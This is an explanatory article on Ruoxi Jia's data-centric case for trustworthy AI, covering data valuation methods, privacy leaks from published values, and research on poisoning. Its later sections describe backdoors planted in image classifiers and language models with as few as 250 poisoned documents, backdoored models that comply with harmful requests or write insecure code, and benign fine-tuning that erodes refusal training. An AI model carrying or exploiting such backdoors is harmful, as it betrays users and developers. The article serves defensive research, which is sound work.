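# Ruoxi Jia's case for data-centric trustworthy and responsible AI

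## What Jia argues about data and trustworthy AI

Ruoxi Jia is an assistant professor of engineering at Virginia Tech, where she runs the Responsible Data Science Lab. She received her doctorate from the University of California, Berkeley, in 2018 and joined Virginia Tech in 2020. She studies the data that developers use to build artificial intelligence (AI) systems: what each part of it is worth, who can tamper with it, and whether anyone should pay the people who supplied it.

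### How a model learns, and where engineers can intervene

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. To build a model that recognises road signs, a car maker's engineers might collect photographs, label each one correctly ("stop", "speed limit") and run them through the model, whose first answers are no better than chance. A training algorithm measures how far the answers are from the labels, works out which small change to each weight would reduce the error, and makes the change. After many thousands of repetitions, the answers mostly match the labels, and the model may also label new photographs correctly. The model learns to recognise a stop sign from the photographs and labels, without anyone writing a rule for what one looks like. If somebody relabels enough stop signs as speed limits, the model will learn that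 too. Language models learn in much the same way, with the next word of a text as the label. Developers then often train the finished model further on a smaller dataset for a particular use, which is called fine-tuning.

Data-centric work means improving such a system by examining and changing its training data. Engineers might remove mislabelled photographs, add pictures of signs at night, or trace a wrong answer back to the examples that caused it. In model-centric work, engineers leave the dataset as it is and change the training objective or the weights, examine what the model computes internally, or monitor its behaviour on the road. The two approaches can overlap. In adversarial training, for instance, engineers add deliberately deceptive inputs to the training set, often generating them from the model's current weights.

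Many researchers besides Jia favour a data-centric approach to trustworthy AI. In *Advances, challenges and opportunities in creating data for trustworthy AI*, Liang, Tadesse and colleagues (2022) observed that developers often shape their datasets by hand, case by case, although those choices critically affect how far the model can be trusted. In *Data Attribution*, Ma (2025) described techniques for estimating how much each training example affects a model, and listed detecting unsafe training data and copyright compensation among their uses. Jia's work also addresses both safety and payment, and her case is unusual in connecting them.

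### Her statements, 2019 to 2026

Jia began with the question of how to price data. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019), which she wrote with colleagues at Berkeley and elsewhere, opens with "How much is my data worth?" and gives two reasons for wanting an answer: to share profits fairly among contributors and to set compensation after a data breach. She also explained the work to a wider audience in a post on Berkeley's AI research blog, which the technology news site Synced (2019) had quoted by 20 December of that year.

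In that post, which AIhub republished as Jia's *What is my data worth?* (2020), she set three requirements for a method of pricing data. The price has to depend on the task, since a patient's medical record is more useful for predicting the disease that patient has than for predicting another. The method has to work with thousands or even billions of contributors. And the price has to reflect how much the data improves the model, a requirement she called fairness and justified partly on security grounds. Some sources are hostile, she wrote, and may attempt data poisoning, which means adding harmful examples to the training data to change what the model learns. Pricing data by its usefulness would pay these sources little or nothing for such examples.

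She gave at least three talks on the subject in 2020. The abstract for the one on 18 February, *Towards a Responsible Data Economy* (2020), puts the question "how much is data worth?" first. Jia predicted that an answer would encourage people to share data and would reduce economic inequality by letting them profit from it. She then added privacy and security as further problems, and mentioned that the same techniques could also help defend against poisoning. Eight days later, in *Towards an Equitable and Trustworthy Economy of Data* (2020), she used nearly the same abstract, without the reference to poisoning. In both, she discussed payment alongside privacy and security without claiming that one leads to the other. In the abstract of *What is my data worth?*, an invited talk at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, she attributed the view that people deserve payment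 to "some economists, politicians, and activists", and herself addressed the question of how much.

Virginia Tech's *Enabling Responsible Data Science*, a profile from Jia's early days on the faculty, covers security and her motives in more detail. As a doctoral student, she analysed sensor data from buildings to control lighting and air conditioning. She realised that such sensing "could represent a significant privacy threat", because a record of who is in a building makes it easy to infer the occupants' habits and relationships. The profile also describes her unease and her ideal future, in which people receive compensation for their data, but these descriptions are in the writer's words rather than hers.

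Jia's best argument for starting with data is in the same profile. As the writer paraphrases it, engineers can draw an explicit boundary around a traditional computer system but not around a machine learning system, because its most crucial ingredient comes directly from the outside world. Jia concludes that "there are many potential attack surfaces". By this argument, a company that has checked every line of its own code may still ship a compromised model. It does not follow that checking the data will succeed, and training data is only one means of attack. Users can also attack a finished model through the text they type, and Jia has worked on this too. She lists among her honours a 2024 prize for a paper on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its makers trained it to refuse. Cleaner training data may make a model harder to jailbreak, but users can still try.

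Her group has always worked on more than data. Virginia Tech also described projects to limit how much private information a model memorises and to build learning algorithms that withstand bad changes in the training set, both of which act mainly on the model.

In March 2023 Virginia Tech interviewed her about a five-year, $500,000 CAREER award, a US National Science Foundation (NSF) grant for early-career faculty. Jia said that bad data gives bad results, or "garbage in, garbage out". She wanted to quantify which data is more valuable so that it could be selected. The interviewer also paraphrased her hope that money could help developers acquire datasets that private owners now hold back. Payment, which in 2020 had been partly a remedy for inequality, was now chiefly a way to obtain data. The article also states, in its own words and not in quotations from her, that valuation lets developers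 eliminate inputs that might bias a model and that it allows appropriate pricing.

By April 2026, Jia's emphasis had moved again. Her homepage describes much of her work as "data intelligence", by which she means methods that diagnose how training data shapes a model's behaviour, change the data to improve "capability, efficiency, and alignment", and protect AI systems against manipulation. Alignment usually means getting a system to act as its makers or users intend, though she does not define it there. The research summary does not mention payment for data. Her students' work shows a similar emphasis. For example, she chaired the committee for Zeng's (2025) doctoral thesis on security, *Understanding and Mitigating Data-Centric Vulnerabilities in Modern AI Systems*. She still writes about economics, however. In *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, Jia, Oala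 and colleagues (2026) argue that the people who create data get almost none of the money it earns.

Jia's most recent grant, NSF award 2613761, is about the reliability of medical AI. She is principal investigator on the $899,998 project, *A Traceable, Cost-Aware, and End-to-End Data Curation Framework for Medical AI*. According to its abstract, medical AI systems are "only as trustworthy as the data used to train and validate them". Researchers write such abstracts to win funding, and nobody signs them as personal opinion, but the project's plan is the most concrete version of her case so far. Errors can enter medical data when a machine takes a scan, software extracts a health record or an expert annotates an image, and hospitals often discover them only after a model has failed some group of patients.

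Jia's three-year project with Wenjie Xiong of Virginia Tech and Ruishan Liu of the University of Southern California began in August 2026, according to *Making Medical AI More Reliable* (Tang, 2026). The team plans to log the full history of every data sample. When a model fails, their software is meant to find the samples responsible, use a language model to suggest why they caused the failure, and recommend the most cost-effective repair. Medical experts would review high-stakes decisions. Patient data is scarce and expensive, so discarding bad records instead of repairing them is often not an option.

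Jia has made no known public statement on catastrophic risk from AI, such as human extinction or the loss of control over advanced systems. Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote both the 2019 paper and the 2026 one, signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, which called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but Song's signature doesn't show what Jia thinks. Jia's own work addresses more immediate harms, such as attackers reconstructing private faces from a recognition model or poisoning its training set.

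### The case in five steps

The account below reconstructs Jia's case from statements she made years apart and for different audiences. She has not published it as a single argument, and some of the connections between the statements are inferences.

1. Training data shapes how a model behaves. Jia says this outright, in the "garbage in, garbage out" interview and on her homepage. A controlled experiment can test it: researchers train the same model twice by the same procedure, on datasets that differ in one known respect, and compare the results.

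2. Researchers can measure the effect of each piece of data. This too is her own claim, and since 2019 her main tool for it has been the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that credits each participant with its average added contribution over all possible groups. The measurement is always relative to a task and to a chosen yardstick of performance, which she calls the utility function. Jia gave a good illustration. She and her co-authors trained a model on images of handwritten digits, some of them adversarial, meaning that someone had altered them to cause misreadings. As the team put more adversarial images into the test, the adversarial training images rose in value and the ordinary ones fell. An example is therefore good or bad only for a purpose. To test the scores themselves, researchers can delete the examples that rank highest, retrain, and check whether performance drops more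 than it does after a random deletion.

3. Measurement exposes bad data and supports fair payment. Jia states both halves, but they need different evidence. For detection, researchers can plant bad examples and see whether these score low. In Jia's own demonstration half the digits carried random noise, and the scores told noisy images from clean ones. Random noise is an easy opponent, though. An attacker who leaves ordinary accuracy intact could escape a score that rests on ordinary accuracy. Fair payment is partly a question of definition. Under the rule she adopted, sources that contribute equally earn equally and a source that adds nothing earns nothing, so a person who spent months gathering redundant records may receive very little. Whether contributors would accept that is something to ask them, and no accuracy test can settle it.

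4. Payment and provenance bring in better data. Provenance is the record of where data came from, under what consent or licence, and how developers used it. Jia's 2020 abstracts predict more sharing, which is a claim about quantity. The claim about quality comes closest to her own words in the paper by Jia and colleagues, who expect fair pay and transparency to broaden contribution and warn that the supply of high-quality data will shrink if creators stay shut out. That is a prediction, and they ran no pilot. The natural test is a field trial that compares what people contribute with and without payment and records. Such a trial should also look for people who tailor their data to the scoring rule, a danger that the paper itself raises. There is some tension, too, with Jia's early worry about sensors, because paying people for personal data gives them a reason to reveal more of it.

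5. Better data makes AI systems more trustworthy. The nearest thing to a direct statement is the grant abstract, together with the homepage's mention of alignment. The inference lies in carrying the point over to data that a fairer market would supply, since Jia and colleagues conclude only that accessible, high-quality data "accelerates AI development". Both of her slogans are also weaker than this step requires. If a system is only as trustworthy as its data, then poor data sets a ceiling, and a developer with excellent data could still build an untrustworthy system by training it towards the wrong objective. The computer scientist Anshuman Chhabra, in *Improving the Safety and Performance of Large Language Models*, makes a related point: better performance alone does not guarantee better safety. A market that prices data by its effect on accuracy will therefore buy accuracy. To buy safety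 it would need a utility function that measures safety, and Jia and colleagues still list the rewarding of contributions to fairness and robustness as an open problem. The relevant experiment changes the data, measures harmful behaviour directly, and compares the gain with what model-side methods achieve on the same system.

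## Measuring the value of training data without exposing it

Jia's case depends on measuring the effect of each piece of training data on a model. The leave-one-out score does this by deleting an example, retraining the model and recording how far its performance falls, but it undervalues duplicates. If a dataset holds two copies of a useful photograph, deleting either one changes nothing, so both score zero.

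### The Shapley value

Jia's main tool, the Shapley value, avoids this flaw because it also counts what an example adds to smaller groups. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the rule in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture. For an example i in a dataset of N examples, the value is

s(i) = (1/N) × Σ [U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S)] / C(N − 1, |S|)

The sum Σ runs over every group S that leaves i out, including the empty group. U is the utility function, and U(S) might be the accuracy, on a set of test photographs, of a model trained on S alone. The square bracket is the gain from adding i to S. |S| is the number of examples in S, and C(N − 1, |S|) is the number of different groups of that size, so the two divisions give every group size the same total weight. The formula is easier to picture if the examples join the dataset one at a time. The value of i is then the change in performance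 when it joins, averaged over all possible orders.

The Shapley value is the only rule that has all of the following properties. The values of the examples add up to the utility of the whole dataset. Examples that contribute equally get equal values, and examples that contribute nothing get zero. Values also add across tasks, so an example's value for recognising stop signs plus its value for recognising speed limits equals its value under the sum of the two utility functions.

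The number of groups doubles with every added example, so 30 photographs form more than a billion groups, and each group needs a freshly trained model. Sampling some of the orders at random helps, but Jia estimated that this method still takes roughly N² log N evaluations for N examples. Her group reduced that to about N(log N)² by using each trained model as evidence about many examples, since a valuable example tends to improve every group that contains it. The number of models to train still grows faster than the dataset.

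### A shortcut for nearest neighbours

*Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) avoids retraining for one simple kind of model, the K-nearest-neighbour classifier. This classifier stores its training examples and labels a new one by looking at the K stored examples most similar to it. Adding an example to a group changes the answer only if that example becomes one of the K nearest. Most of the terms in the Shapley formula are therefore zero, and the rest reduce to a short calculation that starts with the stored example furthest from the new one and works inwards.

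An example with K = 1 has a test photograph of a stop sign and three training photographs. A is the most similar to the test photograph and is labelled "stop". B is the next most similar but is mislabelled "speed limit". C is the least similar and is labelled "stop". The utility of a group of training photographs is 1 if the one most similar to the test photograph has the right label, and 0 otherwise.

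The furthest photograph gets 1/N if its label is right and 0 if it is wrong, so C gets 1/3. Every other photograph gets the value of the next photograph further away, plus a correction. For the photograph in position i, counting from the nearest, the correction is (r(i) − r(i + 1))/K × min(K, i)/i, where r is 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one. B is in position 2, so its value is 1/3 + (0 − 1) × 1/2 = −1/6. A is in position 1, so its value is −1/6 + (1 − 0) × 1 = 5/6. The three values sum to 1, the utility of the whole set.

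The mislabelled photograph, B, has a negative value. It affects the result in only one of the six possible orders, which is C, B, A. C alone gives the right answer, B then replaces it as the nearest neighbour and makes the answer wrong, and A corrects it. Leave-one-out would give B a value of zero, because A is nearer and deleting B from the full set changes nothing.

Sorting the photographs by distance takes most of the computation, so computing time grows only as N log N. Jia and colleagues calculated exact values for about a million images from ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, in 11 seconds per test image. In another run that Jia described, her team valued 1.5 million Flickr images in a few seconds per test image on a single processor, and the top-valued images had similar content to the test image. This is good evidence that the method is fast but weaker evidence that it is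 accurate, because a nearest-neighbour method favours similar images by design. Jia's demonstration with noisy handwritten digits from the MNIST collection is a better check of accuracy, because the team knew in advance which images were bad. In *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"*, Wang and Jia (2023) later changed the utility function to better reflect the classifier's performance, which made the detection of mislabelled examples more accurate on most datasets.

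Most modern AI systems are neural networks, though. For these, Jia and colleagues suggested using a nearest-neighbour classifier as a stand-in. It runs on the features that the network computes just before its answer, with K chosen so that the two models perform similarly. On a small dataset of flower measurements, the nearest-neighbour values correlated with those for logistic regression, another simple model. But the stand-in cannot distinguish between neighbouring examples that share a label, and its values describe how it learns rather than how the network does.

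### Values that change from run to run

Valuing data with the network itself introduces randomness. Training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so two models trained on the same group will score differently. In *Data Banzhaf*, Wang and Jia (2022) measured this effect by estimating the values of 20 photographs, five of them mislabelled, in five runs that differed only in their random seed. The Shapley rankings from these runs had an average Spearman correlation of 0.038, on a scale where 1 means identical orders and about 0 means unrelated ones, so a contributor's pay based on them would depend mostly on chance.

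Wang and Jia's remedy is the Banzhaf value, another old rule from game theory, which averages a data point's contribution over all groups, weighting each group equally. The Shapley formula gives every group size the same total weight, and since there are few very small or very large groups, each of those counts heavily. One unlucky training run on such a group can change the ranking. They proved that, in the worst case, the Banzhaf value tolerates more error in the performance scores than any other rule in a family that includes the Shapley value and leave-one-out. On the same photographs, it raised the correlation between runs to 0.856.

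Banzhaf values need not add up to the whole utility. In the stop-sign example they are 3/4 for A, −1/4 for B and 1/4 for C, which sum to 3/4. This is a problem for dividing a payment but not for cleaning a dataset, which requires only the ranking. A stable ranking may also be consistently wrong. When the researchers flipped a tenth of the labels in each of 13 datasets and flagged the lowest-valued tenth of the examples, the Banzhaf value did best on six. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, it caught about 22% of the flipped labels, against 15% for the Shapley value and 10% for guessing.

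### Comparing datasets without training on them

One option is to value data without training a model, which avoids the computation and noise that training adds. *LAVA* (Just, Kang and colleagues, 2023) uses optimal transport to compare the training set with a validation set, a smaller collection that somebody has already checked. Each dataset can be pictured as a heap of earth spread evenly over its examples. The distance between the two datasets is the least work needed to reshape one heap into the other, where work is the amount of earth times how far it travels.

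The distance between two examples depends on both their images and their labels. "Frog" and "cat" have no natural distance, so the team solved another transport problem, between all the images labelled "frog" and all those labelled "cat", and used the result as the distance between the labels. A photograph of a cat labelled "frog" therefore has to move far to match either a correctly labelled frog, whose image is different, or a correctly labelled cat, whose label is different.

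The software that finds the plan requiring the least work also calculates, without extra computation, how fast the total work would rise if a given training example carried slightly more earth and the others slightly less. LAVA reverses the sign of this rate and uses the result as the example's value. The team also proved, under assumptions about how smoothly the model and the labels vary, that a model's error on the validation set exceeds its training error by at most a multiple of the transport distance plus an error term. When that term is small, a short distance suggests that validation error will not be much higher than training error, but a long distance does not prove that the data is bad.

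An exact solution is slow for large datasets, so the team used an approximation whose running time grows almost in proportion to the dataset's size. In their main noise test, they added heavy noise to 12,500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and all 12,500 were among the 15,000 images LAVA valued lowest. LAVA did less well when the bad images resembled the good ones. About 94% of the first 500 images it flagged were deer when deer were hidden in the "truck" class, but fewer than half were cats when cats were hidden among dogs.

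LAVA isn't entirely model-free, because the team first trained a network on 10,000 validation images to turn pictures into features. But they trained nothing on the data being valued, so a buyer could use the method before deciding what to build. LAVA also has to process the entire dataset at once. *SAVA* (2024) removed that limit by working in batches, and its tests included datasets with millions of examples. A more serious restriction for Jia's purposes, which Just and colleagues acknowledged, is that LAVA is not flexible enough for goals other than accuracy, such as fairness.

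### Adding up effects during a single training run

In *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, Wang, Mittal, Jia and colleagues (2024) instead measured the value of data while training the real model. They argued that stand-in models learn differently from the real one, and that repeated retraining gives an example's average effect over many possible models, when the developer wants to know its effect on the one in use.

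1. At each step the training algorithm takes a batch of examples and computes a gradient for each, which indicates how to change the weights to reduce the error on that example.
2. The method computes the same kind of gradient for a validation example, which represents the performance that the developer cares about.
3. It multiplies the two gradients together as a dot product. The result is positive if learning from the training example also reduces the validation error, and negative if it makes that error worse.
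4. Because each step is small, the effects of the examples in a batch very nearly add up. The dot product times the step size is therefore, to a good approximation, the example's Shapley value for that step, and nobody has to try out different groups.
5. Values add across tasks, and they add across steps in the same way. An example's total is its value summed over the whole run.

A more exact version includes a term for how the examples in a batch interact, which spreads the credit among near-duplicates. The simpler version ran at almost the speed of ordinary training because it computes the dot products from numbers that training already produces. The more exact version took about twice as long.

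They tried the method on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with about 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from the Pile, a public text collection that its makers had already filtered. About 16% of the passages had negative values. The team removed these passages, trained again, and reached the same test error in around 25% fewer steps. That is a real saving, but they compared the result only with the uncleaned data and with another attribution method, and a quality filter that needs little compute might have done as well. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) called for that comparison in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, with the compute used for the attribution scores included.

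In another experiment, which bears on copyright, the researchers had GPT-4 write new texts that resembled a training passage to varying degrees. They then ranked about 320,000 training passages by their contribution to each new text. When the new text shared only a topic with the original passage, the original still ranked about 142nd on average, compared with about 20,917th when passages were ranked by word overlap. A passage can evidently help a model produce text that has little wording in common with it.

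The method needs its validation data before training begins. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) lists this as a key limitation, since developers sometimes choose a validation set only after training. This limitation matters especially for safety, because the failures developers most want to trace are often ones they did not think to test for. Wang and colleagues suggest saving copies of the model during training and using them to estimate the values later.

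Sums along the training path may also not accurately reflect an example's effect. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, tested a related method, which estimates how removing an example at one step would change the finished model. They compared its rankings with those obtained by removing examples and retraining. Such formulas usually assume that the weights move straight along the gradient, but developers nearly always use an optimiser called AdamW, which rescales each step and carries over momentum from earlier ones. For GPT-2, the standard formula's correlation with the retraining results was between 0.37 and 0.48, depending on the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. A formula rewritten for AdamW reached 0.73 to 0.84. For a one-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama model, the correction raised the range from 0.16–0.33 to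 0.28–0.67. Errors grew with the learning rate and with the number of training steps remaining.

Wang and colleagues make the same simplifying assumption, and *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) addresses that gap. Deng and colleagues' figures are for a different method, so they do not directly apply. Still, a ranking that has a 0.4 correlation with the true one might be good enough for cleaning a dataset but not for deciding how much to pay a particular person.

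### When the scores select well

Even if the values were exact, choosing the highest-valued examples may not produce the best small training set. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which Jia also co-authored, proved that without some knowledge of the utility function, this method can be no better than guessing.

Their example has three contributors and a test that draws equally on three kinds of data. In the first case, each contributor holds a different kind. In the second, contributors 1 and 2 hold identical data covering two kinds, and contributor 3 holds the remaining kind. Every contributor has a Shapley value of 1/3 in both cases, so the values alone can't show which two contributors to choose. Any pair scores 2/3 in the first case, but in the second, contributors 1 and 3 together score a perfect 1, while 1 and 2 score only 2/3 because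 their data is the same.

Shapley values work better when the data is a mixture of good and bad. If swapping a bad example for a clean one never hurts the model, they rank all the clean examples first. The experiments fit the theory. On clean datasets, choosing the top-valued examples worked about as well as choosing at random. After the researchers flipped many of the labels, the same procedure matched or beat the best of 50,000 random selections. The scores are more dependable for removing bad examples than for choosing among good ones, and a market would need to do both.

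Data's past contribution to a model is also a poor guide to what the model should learn next. Matlin and colleagues point out that data that helped form an ability may add little once the model has it, and that data that had no effect earlier may become useful.

### What a fair division settles

In this literature, "fair" refers to the properties of the formula. The division is unique only after someone has chosen the utility function and the list of participants, and both choices affect how much each participant is paid. Jia and colleagues also considered a version that follows the same rules but counts the analyst who trains the model as a participant. In this version, data is worth nothing without the analyst's work, and the analyst receives the largest share. In the stop-sign example, the analyst would receive 7/12, and the remaining 5/12 would be divided among the three photographs.

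A contributor's value also depends on what other people contribute. Without contributor 2 in the three-way example, contributor 1 would have received 2/3 instead of 1/3 for the same data. That is reasonable for a price, because duplicates are less useful, but it is harder to defend as a measure of what someone deserves if that depends at all on effort, risk or sacrifice. Wang and colleagues conclude from the paraphrase experiment that some owners should receive royalties, but the experiment measures only their contribution, and the conclusion also needs a moral or legal premise. Matlin and colleagues also point out that measuring a contribution "never confers permission to train on contested data".

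Jia and colleagues recognised in 2019 that values computed from a biased model might inherit its bias, and proposed that buyers and contributors agree on a utility function that gives unfair models lower scores. Jia's case also needs a utility function for safety, which could work the same way if someone can measure harmful behaviour. But because Shapley values add across tasks, an example that makes a model slightly more dangerous and much more accurate can still have a high total value. Matlin and colleagues would keep the measures separate, so that a gain on one cannot make up for an unacceptable loss on another. That seems safer, though it lacks the single number that makes pricing convenient.

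### What a published value reveals about other people

Because every value depends on the rest of the dataset, publishing one reveals something about the other data. Suppose B's owner in the stop-sign example knows about A and learns that B is worth −1/6. B would be worth 0 if the dataset contained only A and B, so the owner can conclude that somebody else has contributed a correctly labelled photograph. If the dataset contained medical records instead, learning that a person's record is in it could reveal a diagnosis.

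In *Threshold KNN-Shapley*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built an attack that uses nearest-neighbour values to detect who is in the dataset. They scored it on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. Most results fell between 0.5 and 0.7, and the highest was 0.765. The leak is modest, but the researchers did not claim to have found the best attack.

Their defence relies on differential privacy, a guarantee that adding or removing any one person's record will barely change the probability of any published result. A parameter called epsilon limits that change, and a smaller epsilon means more privacy. The usual method adds random noise in proportion to the most that one record could change the result. With ordinary nearest-neighbour values, one record can change a value by more than the value's own size, so the necessary noise obscures it.

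Wang and colleagues therefore changed the classifier to use every example within a fixed distance of the test point instead of the K nearest examples. An example's Shapley value then depends on three counts: how many other examples there are, how many lie within the distance, and how many of those have the right label. One person's record changes each count by at most one, so a little noise is enough to protect that person's privacy. The platform adds noise to the counts, rounds them and calculates everyone's values from the same noisy counts, which protects people even if other contributors pool their results.

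Privacy reduced accuracy only slightly. On the 2dPlanes dataset, the private values scored 0.913 at detecting mislabelled examples with an epsilon of 1, and 0.883 with the much stricter 0.1, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. Adding noise directly to the ordinary nearest-neighbour values gave about 0.5, no better than guessing. Without noise, the threshold version did about as well as the original and ran around 30% faster on large datasets.

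The guarantee covers only what the published values reveal. The platform still sees everyone's raw records, and the validation set has no protection. Attackers can also sometimes reconstruct training examples from a finished model, and adding noise to the values doesn't prevent this.

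## Experiments on poisoned data and fine-tuning, compared with model-side safety work

Value scores based on accuracy are likely to miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a model learns from poisoned examples and shows only when its input contains a particular signal. A road-sign classifier with a backdoor could pass every ordinary test and misread a stop sign only when the signal is present, so its makers need another way to find the poisoned examples.

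### Finding a clean sample

Many defences against poisoning start from a small "base set" of examples that the defender knows to be clean. A company that collected all its data from the internet has no such set. In *META-SIFT*, a paper from Jia's group, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) first tested how much this matters by adding bad examples to the base sets of five published defences. One detector caught 99.95% of poisoned images with a clean base set, but 3.11% when one of the set's 100 images was poisoned. A method for removing backdoors from traffic-sign classifiers cut the attack's success rate to about 13% with a clean base set, but the rate was 82% when eight of the set's 1,000 images were poisoned. A method for training on mislabelled data held up better, losing about nine percentage points of accuracy when a fifth of its base set was bad.

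To test whether people could find poisoned data by checking the base set, the team recruited 48 inspectors from three data-labelling companies and gave each one 1,000 small photographs, a tenth of them poisoned. The inspectors caught about 92% of the images in which only the label was wrong. When the label was right and only the pixels differed, they missed more than 86%, compared with about 90% for guessing.

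Meta-Sift automates the search. It assumes that poisoned examples follow different patterns from clean ones, so a model trained only on clean data should predict the poisoned data badly. The software therefore looks for a way to split the dataset so that a model trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other. There are far too many splits to try them all, so it approximates:

1. It trains a model briefly on the whole dataset.
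2. A second, much smaller network gives each example a weight between 0 and 1, based on the first model's error on it. A high weight places the example in the training part.
3. The software adjusts the second network so that a model trained on the high-weight examples makes larger errors on the low-weight ones.
4. It trains several such pairs of networks, runs each on slightly altered copies of the images, averages the weights and keeps the highest-weighted images in each class.

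On CIFAR-10, the 1,000 images that Meta-Sift chose contained no poison under any of 12 attacks. It also chose no poisoned images under nine attacks on three small subsets of ImageNet. Five older automated methods often did worse than random selection. The sample stayed clean even when the researchers used full knowledge of the method to disguise the poison. With a sifted base set, the traffic-sign defence cut the attack's success rate to 11%, slightly lower than with a set known to be clean. But Meta-Sift can reliably identify only about 5% of a dataset as clean, which is too little to train a good model, and Zeng and colleagues tested it only on image classification.

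### Checking the rest of the dataset

In *ASSET*, Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023) needed a base set of 1,000 clean, unlabelled images to check a whole training set. Their software trains a detector network with two opposing steps. The first uses the clean images and pushes the network towards flat outputs, which favour no class over another. The second uses the suspect dataset and pushes the other way. Clean images in the suspect dataset resemble the base set, so the two steps roughly cancel out for them. Poisoned images get only the second push, so they score higher.

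If poison is rare, the second step acts almost entirely on clean images and the gap closes. ASSET therefore first picks out the most suspicious images in each batch and applies the second step only to those. At the end, it fits a bell curve to the lower-scoring half of the dataset and flags images that fall far outside it.

Jia and her co-authors compared ASSET with seven other detectors across 56 attack settings. They covered three kinds of training, because developers now often train a model on unlabelled data first or start from somebody else's model. These are average results on CIFAR-10:

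| Kind of training | ASSET's detection rate | Best rival's detection rate | ASSET's false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, with labels | 95.8% | 83.5% | 1.49% |
| On unlabelled images first | 95.0% | 25.7% | 0.54% |
| Fine-tuning an existing model | 97.2% | 70.4% | 0.50% |

Averages can mislead when there is an attacker. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, which Jia co-signed, that an attacker may be able to trigger a fault every time, even if it would occur by accident only once in a million. ASSET's worst result therefore matters more than its average, and that result is still good. After the team removed the flagged images and trained from scratch with labels, the most successful attack worked 9.68% of the time, about the rate of random guessing among ten classes. With each rival method, at least one attack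 still worked more than 90% of the time.

This is strong evidence that a data check can stop known attacks on image classifiers. Pan and colleagues also cite a theorem that a perfect detector exists if poisoned examples never occur naturally in clean data. The theorem doesn't show how to find that detector, and it doesn't apply when the harmful examples are ordinary ones that also occur in clean data.

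### Large language models

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in every size of model tested, and that 100 were not enough in any. For the study, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and tried to plant a backdoor that would make them produce gibberish. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text.

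For the largest models, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. The smallest share of poison in ASSET's main tests was 0.05%, about 300 times as much. It is not known whether detection still works on text when poison is so rare. If it caught 95%, about 12 of the 250 documents would remain, far fewer than the 100 that failed, though an attacker could respond by planting more. False alarms are probably a smaller problem. At ASSET's rate of 1.49%, a filter would discard nearly 4 billion tokens of clean text to remove 420,000 poisoned ones, a loss that a developer with 260 billion tokens can accept.

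Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. The speed depended on how the poison had been mixed into the training data.

### Repairing a poisoned model

Someone who downloads a finished model usually cannot check its training data. Jia's group also has a method for this situation, *BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024), which acts on the model. Each layer of a language model represents a text as long lists of numbers. The method starts from the observation that, in models with backdoors, these numbers shifted in roughly the same direction when the secret signal was present, whatever the request was.

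BEEAR lets a defender use this without knowing the signal. It searches for a shift in the numbers in one layer that makes the model comply with harmful requests. It then fine-tunes the model to respond safely despite the shift, and also trains it on ordinary tasks to keep it useful. The two steps alternate until the model's performance settles. Zeng and colleagues tried the method on eight models with backdoors. The success rate of attacks through poisoned human feedback fell from over 95% to under 1%. For a backdoor that made a model write insecure code, it fell from 47% to 0%.

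The user has to supply examples of wanted and unwanted behaviour, so a backdoor that does something nobody thought to list could survive. Earlier researchers had found that more safety training, another model-side method, failed to remove such backdoors, and that one form of adversarial training could strengthen them. A data check is the better first defence for a developer who controls the training set, because it can keep the backdoor from forming. Anyone who receives the model after training has to rely on model-side methods.

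### Harmless data that weakens safety training

Fine-tuning can undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests, even without an attacker. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), which Jia co-authored, showed this for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, two chat models that are now long out of date. The team fine-tuned each model with a single pass through Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. They then tested the models on 330 requests that the makers' usage policies forbid, and used GPT-4 to rate how harmful each answer was. The share of answers with the worst rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Fine-tuning on Dolly, another ordinary collection, weakened safety somewhat less.

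This is harder to catch with a data check than poisoning, because no single example is bad. The researchers suggested that the model forgets part of its earlier training, or that practice in being helpful makes it less likely to refuse. The damage to Llama-2 also tended to grow with a higher learning rate and smaller batches, which are training settings rather than properties of the data. Mixing in examples of refusals helped only partly. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate after fine-tuning on Alpaca was 19.7% with 500 of these examples and 22.1% with 1,000.

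*DataRx* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in three newer models fine-tuned on seven specific tasks. Raising the learning rate tenfold made the safety losses much larger but usually improved results on the task, so a well-meaning user has a reason to choose the higher rate. An earlier study had concluded that such users were unlikely to produce a harmful model by accident. Zhang and colleagues think that study may have used lower learning rates and models that were safer to begin with.

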